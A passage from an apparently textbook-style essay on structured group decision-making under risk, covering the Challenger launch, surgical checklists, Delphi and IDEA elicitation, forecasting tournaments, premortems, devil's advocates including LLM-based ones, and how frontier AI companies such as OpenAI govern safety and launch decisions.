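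Thiokol had something close to a veto as well, since Hardy had said he wouldn't launch against its advice. But the veto belonged to the company, so its managers could give it up over the engineers' objections. If Boisjoly had held it himself, the launch would presumably have waited. He might also have stopped flights that would have been safe, so giving him a veto would be worthwhile only if the delays did little harm compared with a disaster.

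### Surgical checklists

A checklist builds pauses into the procedure, so nobody has to demand one. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items and three pauses: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. The team confirms the patient's identity and the operation, checks that the patient has received any necessary antibiotics on time, and reviews what could go wrong. Members also introduce themselves by name and role, partly to make it easier for junior staff to speak up later.

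Two large studies of the checklist had very different results. Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested it in eight hospitals around the world. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, comparing the three months before each adopted a checklist with three months after.

| | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
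| Eight hospitals | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The study covered more than 200,000 operations, enough to rule out anything close to a halving of deaths there, but not a reduction of, say, 10%.

Some of the difference may arise because Ontario's death rate before the checklist was already lower than the eight hospitals' rate after it, which left less room for improvement. Within the earlier study, too, the fall in deaths was clear only in the four hospitals in poorer countries.

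The earlier study may also have overstated the checklist's benefit. It compared each hospital with its own past, so its estimate would have included any improvement that was coming anyway, and staff may take more care when they know researchers are watching. Ontario's study also compared results before and after the checklist, but it used routine records from nearly every hospital in the province rather than from a few that had agreed to take part in a trial.

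Hospitals may have used the checklist differently, and this is the explanation that matters most for candour. The eight hospitals trained their teams and had local leaders for the project. Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist, and they reported using it almost always, but staff can complete a form without having the conversation. In 2012 Shauna Levy and colleagues watched 142 operations at a children's hospital that recorded full compliance with the pre-incision part of its checklist. On average, the teams carried out 4 of the 13 checks.

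A Norwegian trial gives this explanation some support. Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist to surgical units in random order, with training, so general improvement over time is a less likely cause of the result. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. But even this trial doesn't show how much of the drop, if any, came from greater candour rather than from better performance of routine tasks such as giving antibiotics on time.

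## Collecting judgements before people discuss them

The pauses in a surgical checklist give junior staff a chance to speak, but by then they may already know what the surgeon thinks. The FDA's simultaneous votes also come after a day of discussion. In other procedures, people record what they think before anyone can influence them.

### Nominal groups, Delphi and IDEA

The *nominal group technique* needs only a meeting room and some paper. Dunham (1998), in *Nominal Group Technique*, gives four steps:

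1. Everyone silently writes down ideas. At the launch meeting, these might be reasons not to launch.
2. Members take turns reading out their ideas, and someone records each one.
3. The group discusses every recorded idea, to clarify and evaluate it.
4. Members vote privately on which ideas matter most, and the votes settle the group's decision.

The engineer can mention the two hot units without interrupting anyone, because her turn will come. Taking turns should help with hidden profiles, where the group needs facts that only one member has. But everyone can see who raised what, so a member who is afraid of the chair can still leave her main worry off the list.

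The *Delphi method*, which researchers at the RAND Corporation designed in the 1950s, removes the names. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe the classical version:

1. Each expert privately tells a facilitator which issues matter.
2. The facilitator turns these into questions with numerical answers, and the experts answer them privately.
3. The facilitator sends everyone a summary, usually the median and the range that contains the middle half of the answers. Experts outside that range may have to give their reasons, anonymously.
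4. The experts revise their answers. The facilitator repeats the last two steps until the answers settle down, then takes the mean or median as the group's judgement.

The *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), described in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018), is a newer variant that adds a discussion. Each expert looks into the question alone, then gives a lower bound, an upper bound, a best estimate, and how sure they are that the true value lies between the bounds. The experts see one another's answers and discuss them with a facilitator. They then make a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages these.

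*A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, a guide for people who run trials on rare diseases, recommends leaving names off the answers so that seniority and reputation don't affect how people judge them. The discussion isn't meant to produce agreement, so experts who still disagree at the end submit different numbers.

### Five estimates of one risk

Suppose five people at the battery company privately estimate the chance that one of the new batteries will catch fire in its first year on sale. Their answers are 1%, 2%, 3%, 10% and 30%. The median is 3% and the mean is 9.2%.

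Suppose also that a delay would remove the risk and cost 5% as much as a fire. The company should then wait if the risk is above 5%, so it would launch if it relied on the median and wait if it relied on the mean.

The company needs to know why the person with the highest estimate wrote 30%. Arguing about which average to use won't help much. The median would still be 3% if she had written 11% or 99%, so it barely reflects how worried she is. The mean depends heavily on her estimate and would be 4% without it.

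She may have misread the question and counted any battery that overheats, whether or not it catches fire. Once somebody clears this up, she might lower her estimate to 2%.

Or she may have noticed something. Five of the forty test units used the supplier's new glue, and both of the hot units were among those five. If the glue made no difference, the chance of that would be

(5/40) × (4/39) ≈ 1.3%

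Every battery on sale will use the new glue. Her colleagues can check this against the records, and if she is right they should raise their own estimates a good deal.

The second round might therefore go in very different directions. In one of them, the facilitator circulates only the median and nobody gives a reason:

| | Estimates (%) | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 1, 2, 3, 10, 30 | 3% | 9.2% |
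| Second round, if she had misread the question | 1, 2, 2, 3, 10 | 2% | 3.6% |
| Second round, if she explains about the glue | 12, 15, 20, 25, 30 | 20% | 20.4% |
| Second round, if people see only the median | 2, 2, 3, 5, 10 | 3% | 4.4% |

The last row is the worrying one because the estimates are much closer together than before and both averages now favour launching, even though nobody has learned anything about the battery.

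If the glue is the reason, the company may do better to run a test than to take an average. It could build twenty more units with the new glue and see how many run hot.

### How well Delphi and IDEA work

Rowe and Wright counted the studies that compared Delphi with other methods. Delphi groups beat ordinary meetings in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. They beat a simple average of separate estimates in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two.

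The first of these counts is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if Delphi and ordinary meetings were equally good, Delphi would still come out ahead at least five times out of six by luck about 11% of the time. For at least twelve out of fourteen, that chance is only 0.6%. However, only five of the twelve found a statistically significant improvement without qualification, and two of those five may have reported the same data. The other seven found smaller gains, or gains only under some conditions.

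Experiments by RAND in 1968 also gave some evidence against ordinary discussion. Students answered about 350 general-knowledge questions, and talking face to face made the groups' estimates less accurate more often than not.

Delphi beats a simple average, which is a little surprising because the average keeps everyone's errors independent. Delphi probably does better because people learn something between rounds. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright gave some panels the average estimate, others only each other's reasons, and others nothing. The panels that saw reasons improved most. Their members changed their estimates less often than the others did, but their changes tended to be in the right direction. In other studies, people who saw only averages did no better than people who just answered the question twice, and sometimes did worse.

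Rowe and Wright also found that the panellists who were most accurate at the start changed their answers least, so the average moved towards those answers. This makes the average more accurate when the people who hold firm know more, but stubborn people who are wrong would pull it away from the right answer.

Extra rounds stop helping fairly soon. In one study, accuracy rose until the fourth round and then levelled off. In another, it rose until the third and then fell. Rowe and Wright suggest three rounds.

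Most of these experiments used students, general-knowledge questions and little or no exchange of reasons. Rowe and Wright argue that such unrepresentative versions are a poor test of the method. Expertise seems to matter. Staff from a computing company and the navy became more accurate over the rounds when they answered questions in their own fields, but less accurate on other questions.

The evidence doesn't consistently favour Delphi over other structured methods. In Rowe and Wright's earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), two studies favoured the nominal group technique, one favoured Delphi and three found little difference. In another experiment, groups whose leaders had instructions on how to run a discussion did better than Delphi groups on a combined measure of the solution's quality and members' acceptance of it. A company that needs nine people to carry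 out a decision may care about acceptance as well as accuracy.

Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA on questions whose answers nobody could know yet. They randomly assigned 76 people to eight groups and asked them to predict 14 things about Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as the number of stranded turtles. Once the data came in, they gave each person and group an error score, where lower is better.

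Most of the gain in accuracy came from averaging. In the first round, the median individual had an error of 0.042 and the median group had an error of 0.032. After the discussion and second estimate, the median group's error was 0.027. Six of the eight groups improved and two got slightly worse. The groups also became better at judging their own uncertainty. Their ranges should have contained the right answer 80% of the time, and the share that did rose from 69% to 77%.

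The second round helped a little. Because every group held a discussion, the study can't separate the effect of talking from the effect of thinking about the questions again.

### Forecasting teams

The largest test of how forecasters should work together took place between 2011 and 2013, in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. Five university teams competed to predict world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of 2011. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 150,000 of the forecasts, which 743 people made about 199 events.

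The Good Judgment Project won the tournament. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the project randomly assigned volunteers to work alone, to work alone but see how other people's forecasts were distributed, or to discuss the questions online in teams. Some also had about 45 minutes of training in probability, which taught them, for example, to start from how often similar events had happened before.

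Forecasters received a *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Someone who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. These are the average scores in the first year for forecasts made midway through a question:

| | No training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.40 | 0.36 |
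| Alone, but seeing others' forecasts | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| In a team | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Discussion helped more than seeing the numbers did, which fits Rowe and Wright's finding about reasons. Team members who commented more also tended to be more accurate.

Mellers and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the results strongly contradict people who think forecasters should work independently, because these scores measure how accurate each person was. The case for independence is that separate errors cancel out in a combined forecast, so a crowd of weaker but independent forecasters could still produce a better average. The teams also had extra training in teamwork, which may explain part of their advantage. And they didn't have to make private forecasts before talking, so the tournament is better evidence for exchanging reasons than for recording judgements first.

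In the second year, the project put its 60 best forecasters into five elite teams. They scored 0.19 midway through a question, against 0.28 for trained people in ordinary teams. They also updated more often, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6. Because the project chose them for their ability, it is hard to say how much they gained from working together.

The project's best formula for combining forecasts gave some people more weight than others, favoured recent forecasts, and pushed the result towards 0% or 100%. Like group polarisation, that push towards the extremes makes sense if people have independent evidence, but if they have all read the same report, it only makes the group overconfident.

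Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) say in *Forecasting tournaments* that training, teamwork, elite teams and better formulas helped forecasters beat the simple average of the crowd. The battery company could easily copy the first two. Weighting people by their record is harder, because the company's five experts have probably made too few comparable predictions to have one. Rowe and Wright recommend equal weights for this reason.

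### What anonymity hides

Colleagues should probably take the 30% more seriously if it came from the engineer who ran the tests than if it came from the head of marketing. Delphi keeps estimates anonymous, so they can't tell. Rowe and Wright accept that people in real meetings know something about each other's strengths, and that this might make ordinary discussion better than the experiments suggest, but they call this conjecture.

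The loss may be small if people are bad at recognising expertise. In the Great Barrier Reef study, neither years of experience nor people's ratings of their own knowledge predicted their accuracy. A group would have done worse by deferring to whoever sounded most precise. Men gave narrower ranges than women, which can look like expertise, but the typical man's ranges contained the right answer 61% of the time, compared with 81% for the typical woman's.

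People can also state the basis for an estimate without signing it, for example by writing "I have read the whole temperature log". But in a small company, everybody knows who reads the log. Anonymity gives the least protection to people who know things nobody else does, even though the group most needs to hear their reasons.

An AI system might help by collecting everyone's reasons and rewording them so that nobody recognises a colleague's style. It could also do harm, since a short summary of five people's reasons might keep what four of them had in common and leave out a point that only the fifth made. *Do AI-Generated Assessments Affect Social Impact Scoring by Human Evaluators?* (Banal-Estañol et al., 2026), an experiment registered in January 2026, has a related design. Assessors score a research proposal, read an AI-generated assessment of it, and can then revise their score. Recording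 the first score makes the AI's influence visible. But the planned measures are whether assessors change their scores and how confident they are, so the trial won't show whether the AI makes them more accurate.

### Shared errors and rare disasters

Estimates can move closer together without becoming more accurate. *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates* used IDEA to estimate how well African plants and animals survive under different land uses. Experts' scores were less spread out in the second round for 85% of the vertebrate estimates and 88% of the plant estimates. The spread would narrow if the discussion cleared up misunderstandings, but also if people drifted towards the average.

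Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. Suppose each expert's estimate of the battery's peak temperature has two sources of error. One is a faulty sensor, which typically throws everyone off by 6 degrees in the same direction. The other is the expert's own mistakes, typically 8 degrees. The typical error in an average of *n* estimates is

√(6² + 8²/*n*)

One expert's estimate is typically wrong by 10 degrees, the average of five by 7, and the average of a hundred still by about 6. This may partly explain why studies comparing Delphi panels of 3 to 11 people found no clear differences in accuracy. To do better, the company needs another sensor rather than more experts.

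Scoring people's forecasts, which worked well in the tournament, is much less useful for rare disasters. Suppose each launch has a 3% chance of ending in a fire. One forecaster correctly says 3% every time, and another says 1%. After each safe launch, the second gets the better Brier score (0.0002 against 0.0018) because she gave the fire a lower probability. She falls behind only if there is a fire, and the first 20 launches have a 54% chance of all being safe. A company that promoted its best-scoring forecaster after 20 launches would therefore probably promote the one who underestimates the risk by two thirds.

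One bad result can also make a sound method look poor. Forecasters in the tournament estimated the chance that a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly how often such things had happened before, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone, although starting from the historical rate was sensible.

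A company can get more feedback on people's predictions by asking about things that happen more often, such as how many of the next hundred test units will exceed 60°C. It will quickly find out who predicts overheating well, though those people may still be poor at predicting fires.

### Scoring the parts before the whole

The procedures so far keep people from influencing each other too early. Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony wanted to stop a person's own first impression from doing the same thing. Their *mediating assessments protocol*, which they set out in MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, would work like this for the battery:

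1. Before looking at the evidence, the company lists the handful of things the decision depends on, such as heat, seals, spare parts and demand.
2. People score each one separately, using only the evidence about that topic. They ignore how important the topic is, and as far as possible they don't see the other scores.
3. The meeting goes through the scores one by one. Nobody gives an opinion on the launch until all the scores are on display.
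4. The group then discusses the decision as a whole and votes.

The production manager, who likes the strong orders, has to score the heat data before he can argue that orders matter more. This should make it harder for him to discount the two units that ran hot without noticing he is doing so, though it won't entirely prevent that if he made up his mind last week.

The idea comes from hiring. In 1956 Kahneman, then in the Israeli army, had interviewers rate recruits on six separate traits instead of giving one overall impression. The average of the six ratings predicted performance better than the overall impressions had. An intuitive judgement made after the six ratings was also useful, and combining it with the average worked best. Dozens of later studies have found that structured interviews lead to more accurate decisions than unstructured ones.

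Far less evidence supports using the method for strategic decisions. Kahneman and colleagues describe a venture capital firm that adopted it. Members of the firm said that it saved time, and thought it had led to distinctly better decisions on several investments. But people who have just changed their procedure are likely to think well of the new one, and Kahneman and colleagues wrote that the quantitative effects "will take years to assess". The method is also harder to test on launches than on hiring, because an army can compare thousands of recruits with their ratings, while a company may launch one battery in five years.

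It isn't clear that the last step should rely on intuition either. Neumann et al. (2021) cite research in which combining scores by a fixed rule, instead of by overall judgement, improved predictions of people's performance by up to 50%. Kahneman and colleagues advise against fixed weights, partly because executives reject them.

A simple average would be a poor rule for the battery. If it scores 9 out of 10 for demand, seals and spare parts but 2 for heat, it averages 7.25 and may still catch fire. Kahneman and colleagues suggest treating the most important topics as make-or-break and assessing them first. The company could decide in advance not to launch if the heat score is below 5, whatever the other scores are.

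## Assigned critics and imagined failures

Scoring heat, seals and spare parts separately can bring out doubts that people already have. But if all nine people at the launch meeting like the plan, they may have few doubts. Some organisations deal with this by making criticism part of somebody's job.

The oldest form of assigned criticism is the *devil's advocate*, a group member whom the chair asks to attack the plan. The name comes from a Catholic Church official who had to argue against each proposed saint. In *dialectical inquiry*, one side presents the plan and the other a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. A *red team* is a separate group that attacks the plan from outside. In a *premortem*, everyone assumes that the plan has already failed and writes down why.

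| Procedure | Who criticises | What the launch meeting might hear |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | One member, or a few | Forty test units are too few to show that the battery is safe |
| Dialectical inquiry | Half the group | Customers care more about safety than price, so the company should add better cooling and launch in spring |
| Red team | People who didn't work on the plan | How they got a test unit to overheat |
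| Premortem | Everyone | Nine people's reasons for an imaginary recall |

A devil's advocate doesn't have to say what the company should do instead. Cosier suggested that a group might get the benefits of dialectical inquiry this way, without working out a second plan. The role would suit the engineer, who has no fix to offer.

A red team may spot problems that insiders have come to accept as normal, but it often has to work from evidence that other people collected. Before the 2011 US raid on the house where Osama bin Laden was believed to be living, officials asked analysts who hadn't worked on the case to look for other explanations. The most sceptical put the chance that he was there at about 40%, far below the estimates of some of the people who had built the case. President Obama still approved the raid, but he didn't necessarily ignore the red team, since a 40% chance may have been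 enough to justify it. Bin Laden was there, but a single outcome doesn't show whose estimate was better.

### Tests of structured conflict

In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with a consensus method, in which members talked until they agreed. Groups of business students recommended a strategy for a company in a case study. Both forms of structured conflict led to better recommendations and better underlying assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were keener to work together again.

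Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, found that the groups that argued did significantly better than the average of their own members, while the consensus groups did not. The consensus groups' result fits Sunstein's remark that groups tend to perform at the level of their average member when nobody can show which answer is right.

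Researchers disagree about which kind of conflict works better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro's *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* studied 25 groups and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry but took longer. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), which used a business game with students and experienced managers, favoured dialectical inquiry for long-term strategy. Its participants were also more satisfied with dialectical inquiry than with consensus, so arguing doesn't always make people unhappy.

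Charles Schwenk pooled the research in a 1990 meta-analysis. The usual baseline was the "expert approach", which *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* describes as basing decisions on analyses and proposals from staff experts. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk found that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who weren't. This is encouraging, but someone who weighs a critique alone doesn't have to contradict a boss. De Dreu and Weingart also warn that the benefits of disagreement disappear quickly as conflict intensifies.

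In the 1986 study, decision quality meant how good a strategy looked on paper. Nobody carried the strategies out, so the study can't show that the companies would have done better.

### Authentic and assigned dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that a role-player could have the same effect as someone who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes how she and her colleagues tested this. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and saw arguments attributed to other people but written by the experimenters. Two of these people agreed with the participant that the sum should be low. In some versions, a third argued for a high sum, either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. His arguments were the same in both cases, so any difference in his effect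 had to come from what participants believed about him.

Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers separated original thoughts from paraphrases of what others had said. The authentic dissenter provoked more original thought, while the devil's advocate mostly led people to think of further support for the view they already held.

In a second experiment, published in 2001, Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers counted and rated participants' solutions. They also varied what participants knew about the advocate's real opinion. The authentic dissenter again did better than the advocate, even when participants knew that the advocate agreed with the position he had to argue.

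In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. Another reason to discount an assigned critic is that his objections are less informative. The engineer's warnings in the earlier example were informative because she objected to only 208 of the 2,000 products. A devil's advocate would object to all 2,000, so listeners can learn nothing from the fact that he objects, only from what he says.

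Nemeth's experiments measured the thoughts and solutions people produced, not the accuracy of their decisions. The compensation case had no correct answer, so it could not test accuracy. Someone who has more original thoughts about a battery may still decide to launch it when she shouldn't.

An assigned critic might also help without provoking any original thought. Like the ally in Asch's experiment, he could make it easier for the engineer to speak, and Nemeth herself notes that even a mistaken challenger can free others to disagree. But the chair should first find out whether anyone already has doubts, because a sincere critic can supply both the challenge and the evidence.

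### What premortems have been shown to do

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) contrasts the premortem with an ordinary critique, in which people ask what *might* go wrong. In a premortem, they imagine that the project has already failed and ask what *did* go wrong. This changes the incentives, because everyone has to describe a failure, whereas someone who predicts one in an ordinary meeting may look disloyal. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who recommend the method to government, think that a good facilitator can make people feel rewarded for finding an insightful way the project could fail.

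Klein describes a military software project in which one member said nothing until the premortem, when he wrote that the program wouldn't run properly on the laptops soldiers would use in the field. The developers already knew a shortcut that would solve the problem, but had been reluctant to mention it.

The evidence is thinner than the method's popularity suggests. In 1989 Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event if they imagined that it had certainly happened than if they imagined that it might. The researchers didn't check whether the reasons were any good, and extra reasons help only if at least one of them is worth knowing. Collins points out in *The premortem* that Klein's article misdescribes the result as a 30% gain in people's ability to identify reasons *correctly*.

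Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem itself in 2010. They asked 178 students to evaluate a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced the students' confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. Their confidence recovered after they suggested improvements.

Nobody carried out the plan, so nobody knows how much confidence it deserved. The result therefore doesn't show that premortems cure overconfidence, although people often cite it as evidence that they do. If a plan has a 90% chance of working, a premortem that lowers people's confidence from 85% to 70% makes their estimate less accurate. Neither experiment shows that premortems lead to better decisions.

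A 2016 study by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff comes closer. They gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new fuse to a torpedo. Expert judges, who didn't know which method each team had used, found that premortem teams identified more risks that were both creative and plausible, and suggested better changes, than brainstorming teams did. The scenario came from a real project, and premortem teams were also better at spotting rare risks that the real planners had missed, which is a rough test of accuracy. But there were only about 20 teams, and premortems normally begin with private writing, which may explain part of their advantage.

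Two posters add reasons for caution about premortems. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found that a premortem lowered students' confidence more than imagining success did. In a second experiment, doing the premortem as a group made no clear difference, but with only 43 students the experiment could easily have missed one. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports studies of 2,345 people who made predictions about sport or their own performance. Premortems lowered their confidence, but also led them to blame failure on bad luck and other things outside their control, and did not make them more likely to do anything to improve their results.

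### A premortem for the battery

The danger, then, is that the nine people write "the supplier let us down", feel less confident and launch the same battery. To avoid this, the company can turn each reason into something to check:

1. The chair announces that a year has passed and the company has recalled every battery. (The National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, which adapts Klein's instructions, has the leader look into a crystal ball and see a total, embarrassing disaster.)
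2. Everyone spends ten minutes privately writing down why it happened.
3. Members take turns reading out one reason each, until the list is complete. The project manager goes first, as Klein recommends, so the person with most to lose has already admitted that the plan could fail.
4. For each reason, the group asks what the company knows now and what it could find out before the launch.

| Reason for the recall | What the company knows now |
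|---|---|
| Batteries overheated in small, hot cupboards | It has tested units only on an open bench at 20°C |
| The supplier's new glue failed | Only five of the forty test units used it |
| Electricians covered the air vents | Nobody outside the company has installed one |
| A rival cut its price | This could hurt sales, but wouldn't cause a recall |

The first three reasons share the weakness that the tests didn't resemble a customer's home. The engineer proposes a new test in which outside electricians would install units made with the new glue in cupboards at 40°C. The launch would stop if any unit went above 60°C.

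She first suggests testing five units. But if one unit in ten would get too hot in these conditions, the chance that all five stay below the limit is 0.9^5, or 59%. With thirty units, it is 0.9^30, or about 4%, so the group chooses thirty.

A one-week delay had to cut the chance of a fire by more than one percentage point to be worthwhile. The test takes two weeks, so it is worthwhile only if the company expects the test, and any repairs it prompts in that time, to cut the chance by more than two percentage points.

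### How criticism becomes a ritual

In the 1960s George Ball, a senior American diplomat, argued repeatedly against escalating the Vietnam War. James Thomson, a former official, wrote in 1968 that colleagues came to treat Ball as their in-house devil's advocate. They invited him to speak and felt that they had given the other side a fair hearing, and the escalation continued.

Ball meant what he said, but the label made it easier to treat his warnings as a performance. People at the battery company could treat a critic's objections the same way if they know the objections are confined to a fixed 15 minutes. One sign of this is that the plans never change. If a useful critic would change one plan in five, there is only about an 11% chance that ten in a row would go through unchanged.

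The company could try several things to prevent this, although the case for them comes mostly from research on silence and ignored warnings, not from experiments on assigned critics:

- The critic should have access to the raw data. Someone who sees only the slides can question the reasoning on them, but won't find two hot units that the slides leave out.
- The chair should have to answer each serious objection in writing before the vote, and say what evidence would change his mind. An objection then can't simply lapse, as the requests for photographs of *Columbia* did.
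- The job should rotate, so that nobody becomes known as the person who always objects. But rotation has a cost, because the head of marketing may not know which questions to ask about heat. She could take the role with the engineer's help.

### Language models as devil's advocates

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can object at every meeting without risking a career. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested a devil's advocate based on GPT-3.5. Groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, with advice from a separate AI model that the researchers had trained on skewed data. A devil's advocate that challenged this advice and responded to what people said helped groups judge when to rely on the advice. Challenging the majority's opinion instead had no significant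 effect on how well groups judged this.

The improvement came mainly on the kinds of case the advice model was trained on, not on the unfamiliar ones where its advice was worst. The groups with the most successful advocate performed best but rated their own performance and teamwork lowest. This resembles the 1986 result, and it means a company shouldn't choose a method by asking people how the meeting felt.

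Newer models may do better. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 138 three-person groups a hidden-profile task about job candidates. In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat and could summarise it, prompt quiet members or argue for another candidate when the group seemed to be agreeing too early. It wasn't told which candidate was best. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of these groups, compared with 32.6% of the groups without it.

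That is a large improvement in actual accuracy, which few studies of devil's advocates have measured. But the experiment didn't test devil's advocacy separately from the summaries and prompts, which may account for most of the gain. A group counted as correct only if it was unanimous, and the groups with AI reached unanimity much more often, so part of the gain may come from helping people agree. Because each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, nobody began as a lone dissenter against a majority.

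Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, studied that situation. They put 96 people in South Korea into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", and gave the junior instructions that led to a different preference. The seniors would decide whether the junior got a bonus. Each group made one decision without AI and another with one of two systems based on GPT-4o. One system raised its own counterarguments. The other did too, and also reworded private messages from the junior and posted them as its own.

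The juniors rated their experience from 1 to 7:

| | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |

The AI's own counterarguments made juniors feel less alone, though no safer. The relay, which the researchers designed to protect them, made them feel more alone and less safe. Juniors sent no more messages with the relay. They typed more, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Lee and colleagues nonetheless say that the relay increased participation.

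One senior explained part of the problem: "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), a second paper on the same experiment, argues that the relay made juniors invisible because it hid who was speaking and the seniors then discounted the message as AI-generated. In effect, the relay replaced a sincere dissenter with an assigned one. Neither system gave juniors much influence over the outcome, since groups chose the seniors' preferred option about 80% of the time.

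Only 12 juniors used each system, and the seniors didn't know that a person might be behind the AI's messages. They might have listened more carefully if they had known, but with only one junior in the group, they could also have guessed who it was.

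## How AI companies make safety decisions

Companies that build language models also hold launch meetings, and the possible losses are far larger than those from a recall. A *frontier AI company* trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have published policies on how they will test for severe risks and guard against them. The policies mostly concern dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, but they also affect who hears about doubts and who can act on them.

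### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. For a new model that might bring such harm closer, it sets out this procedure:

1. Staff run automated tests. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have crossed a danger threshold. Staff write up the results in one report and the planned safeguards in another.
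2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reads the reports. It can ask for more tests or for outside opinions, and then makes a recommendation.
3. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to launch.
4. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information, and the board can reverse the decision.

The advisory group has no veto. The framework says the group can't "filibuster", meaning the chief executive can decide without it. He or his designate also appoints its members to one-year terms and chooses its chair, who settles any decision the group has to make. A member who hopes for another term has a personal reason to go along with the chief executive, though there is no evidence that anyone has done so.

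OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, but not how many members disagreed, which could matter a lot. Suppose the group has seven members (OpenAI doesn't give the number), and each has independent evidence that favours the right answer by 2 to 1. If all seven think the model is safe to launch, the odds that they are right are 128 to 1. If they split four to three, the odds that the majority is right are only 2 to 1. A chief executive who reads only that "the group recommends launching" can't tell whether the group was unanimous or narrowly split.

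The framework does not require the chief executive to answer the group's objections if he overrules it. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. They can also report breaches of the framework under a separate policy on raising concerns.

OpenAI's framework sets out one decision in advance with unusual clarity. If a model reaches the "Critical" level in cyberattacks, the company should halt work on that model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that a model called Astra might have reached that level, and said it was rewriting the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI had paused some training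 for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold.

OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the limit, so the rewrite isn't in itself a sign of bad faith. But OpenAI also sets the limit, judges whether a model has reached it and can change it. The launch constraint on the space shuttle had the same weakness.

The 2025 text still appears to be the latest version. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy Californian and European law, refers readers to that text for how deployment decisions work. According to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of news coverage, OpenAI has since dissolved its Preparedness team, which gathered the evidence for these decisions, and given its duties to other groups. If those groups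 also build the models, they may know more about them but will have a greater stake in launching them.

### Safety cases, dissent reports and vetoes

In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for deciding whether to start or continue a training run. They rely on *safety cases*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used them. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, where Thiokol's engineers had expected it to be.

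卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, summarises the procedure:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
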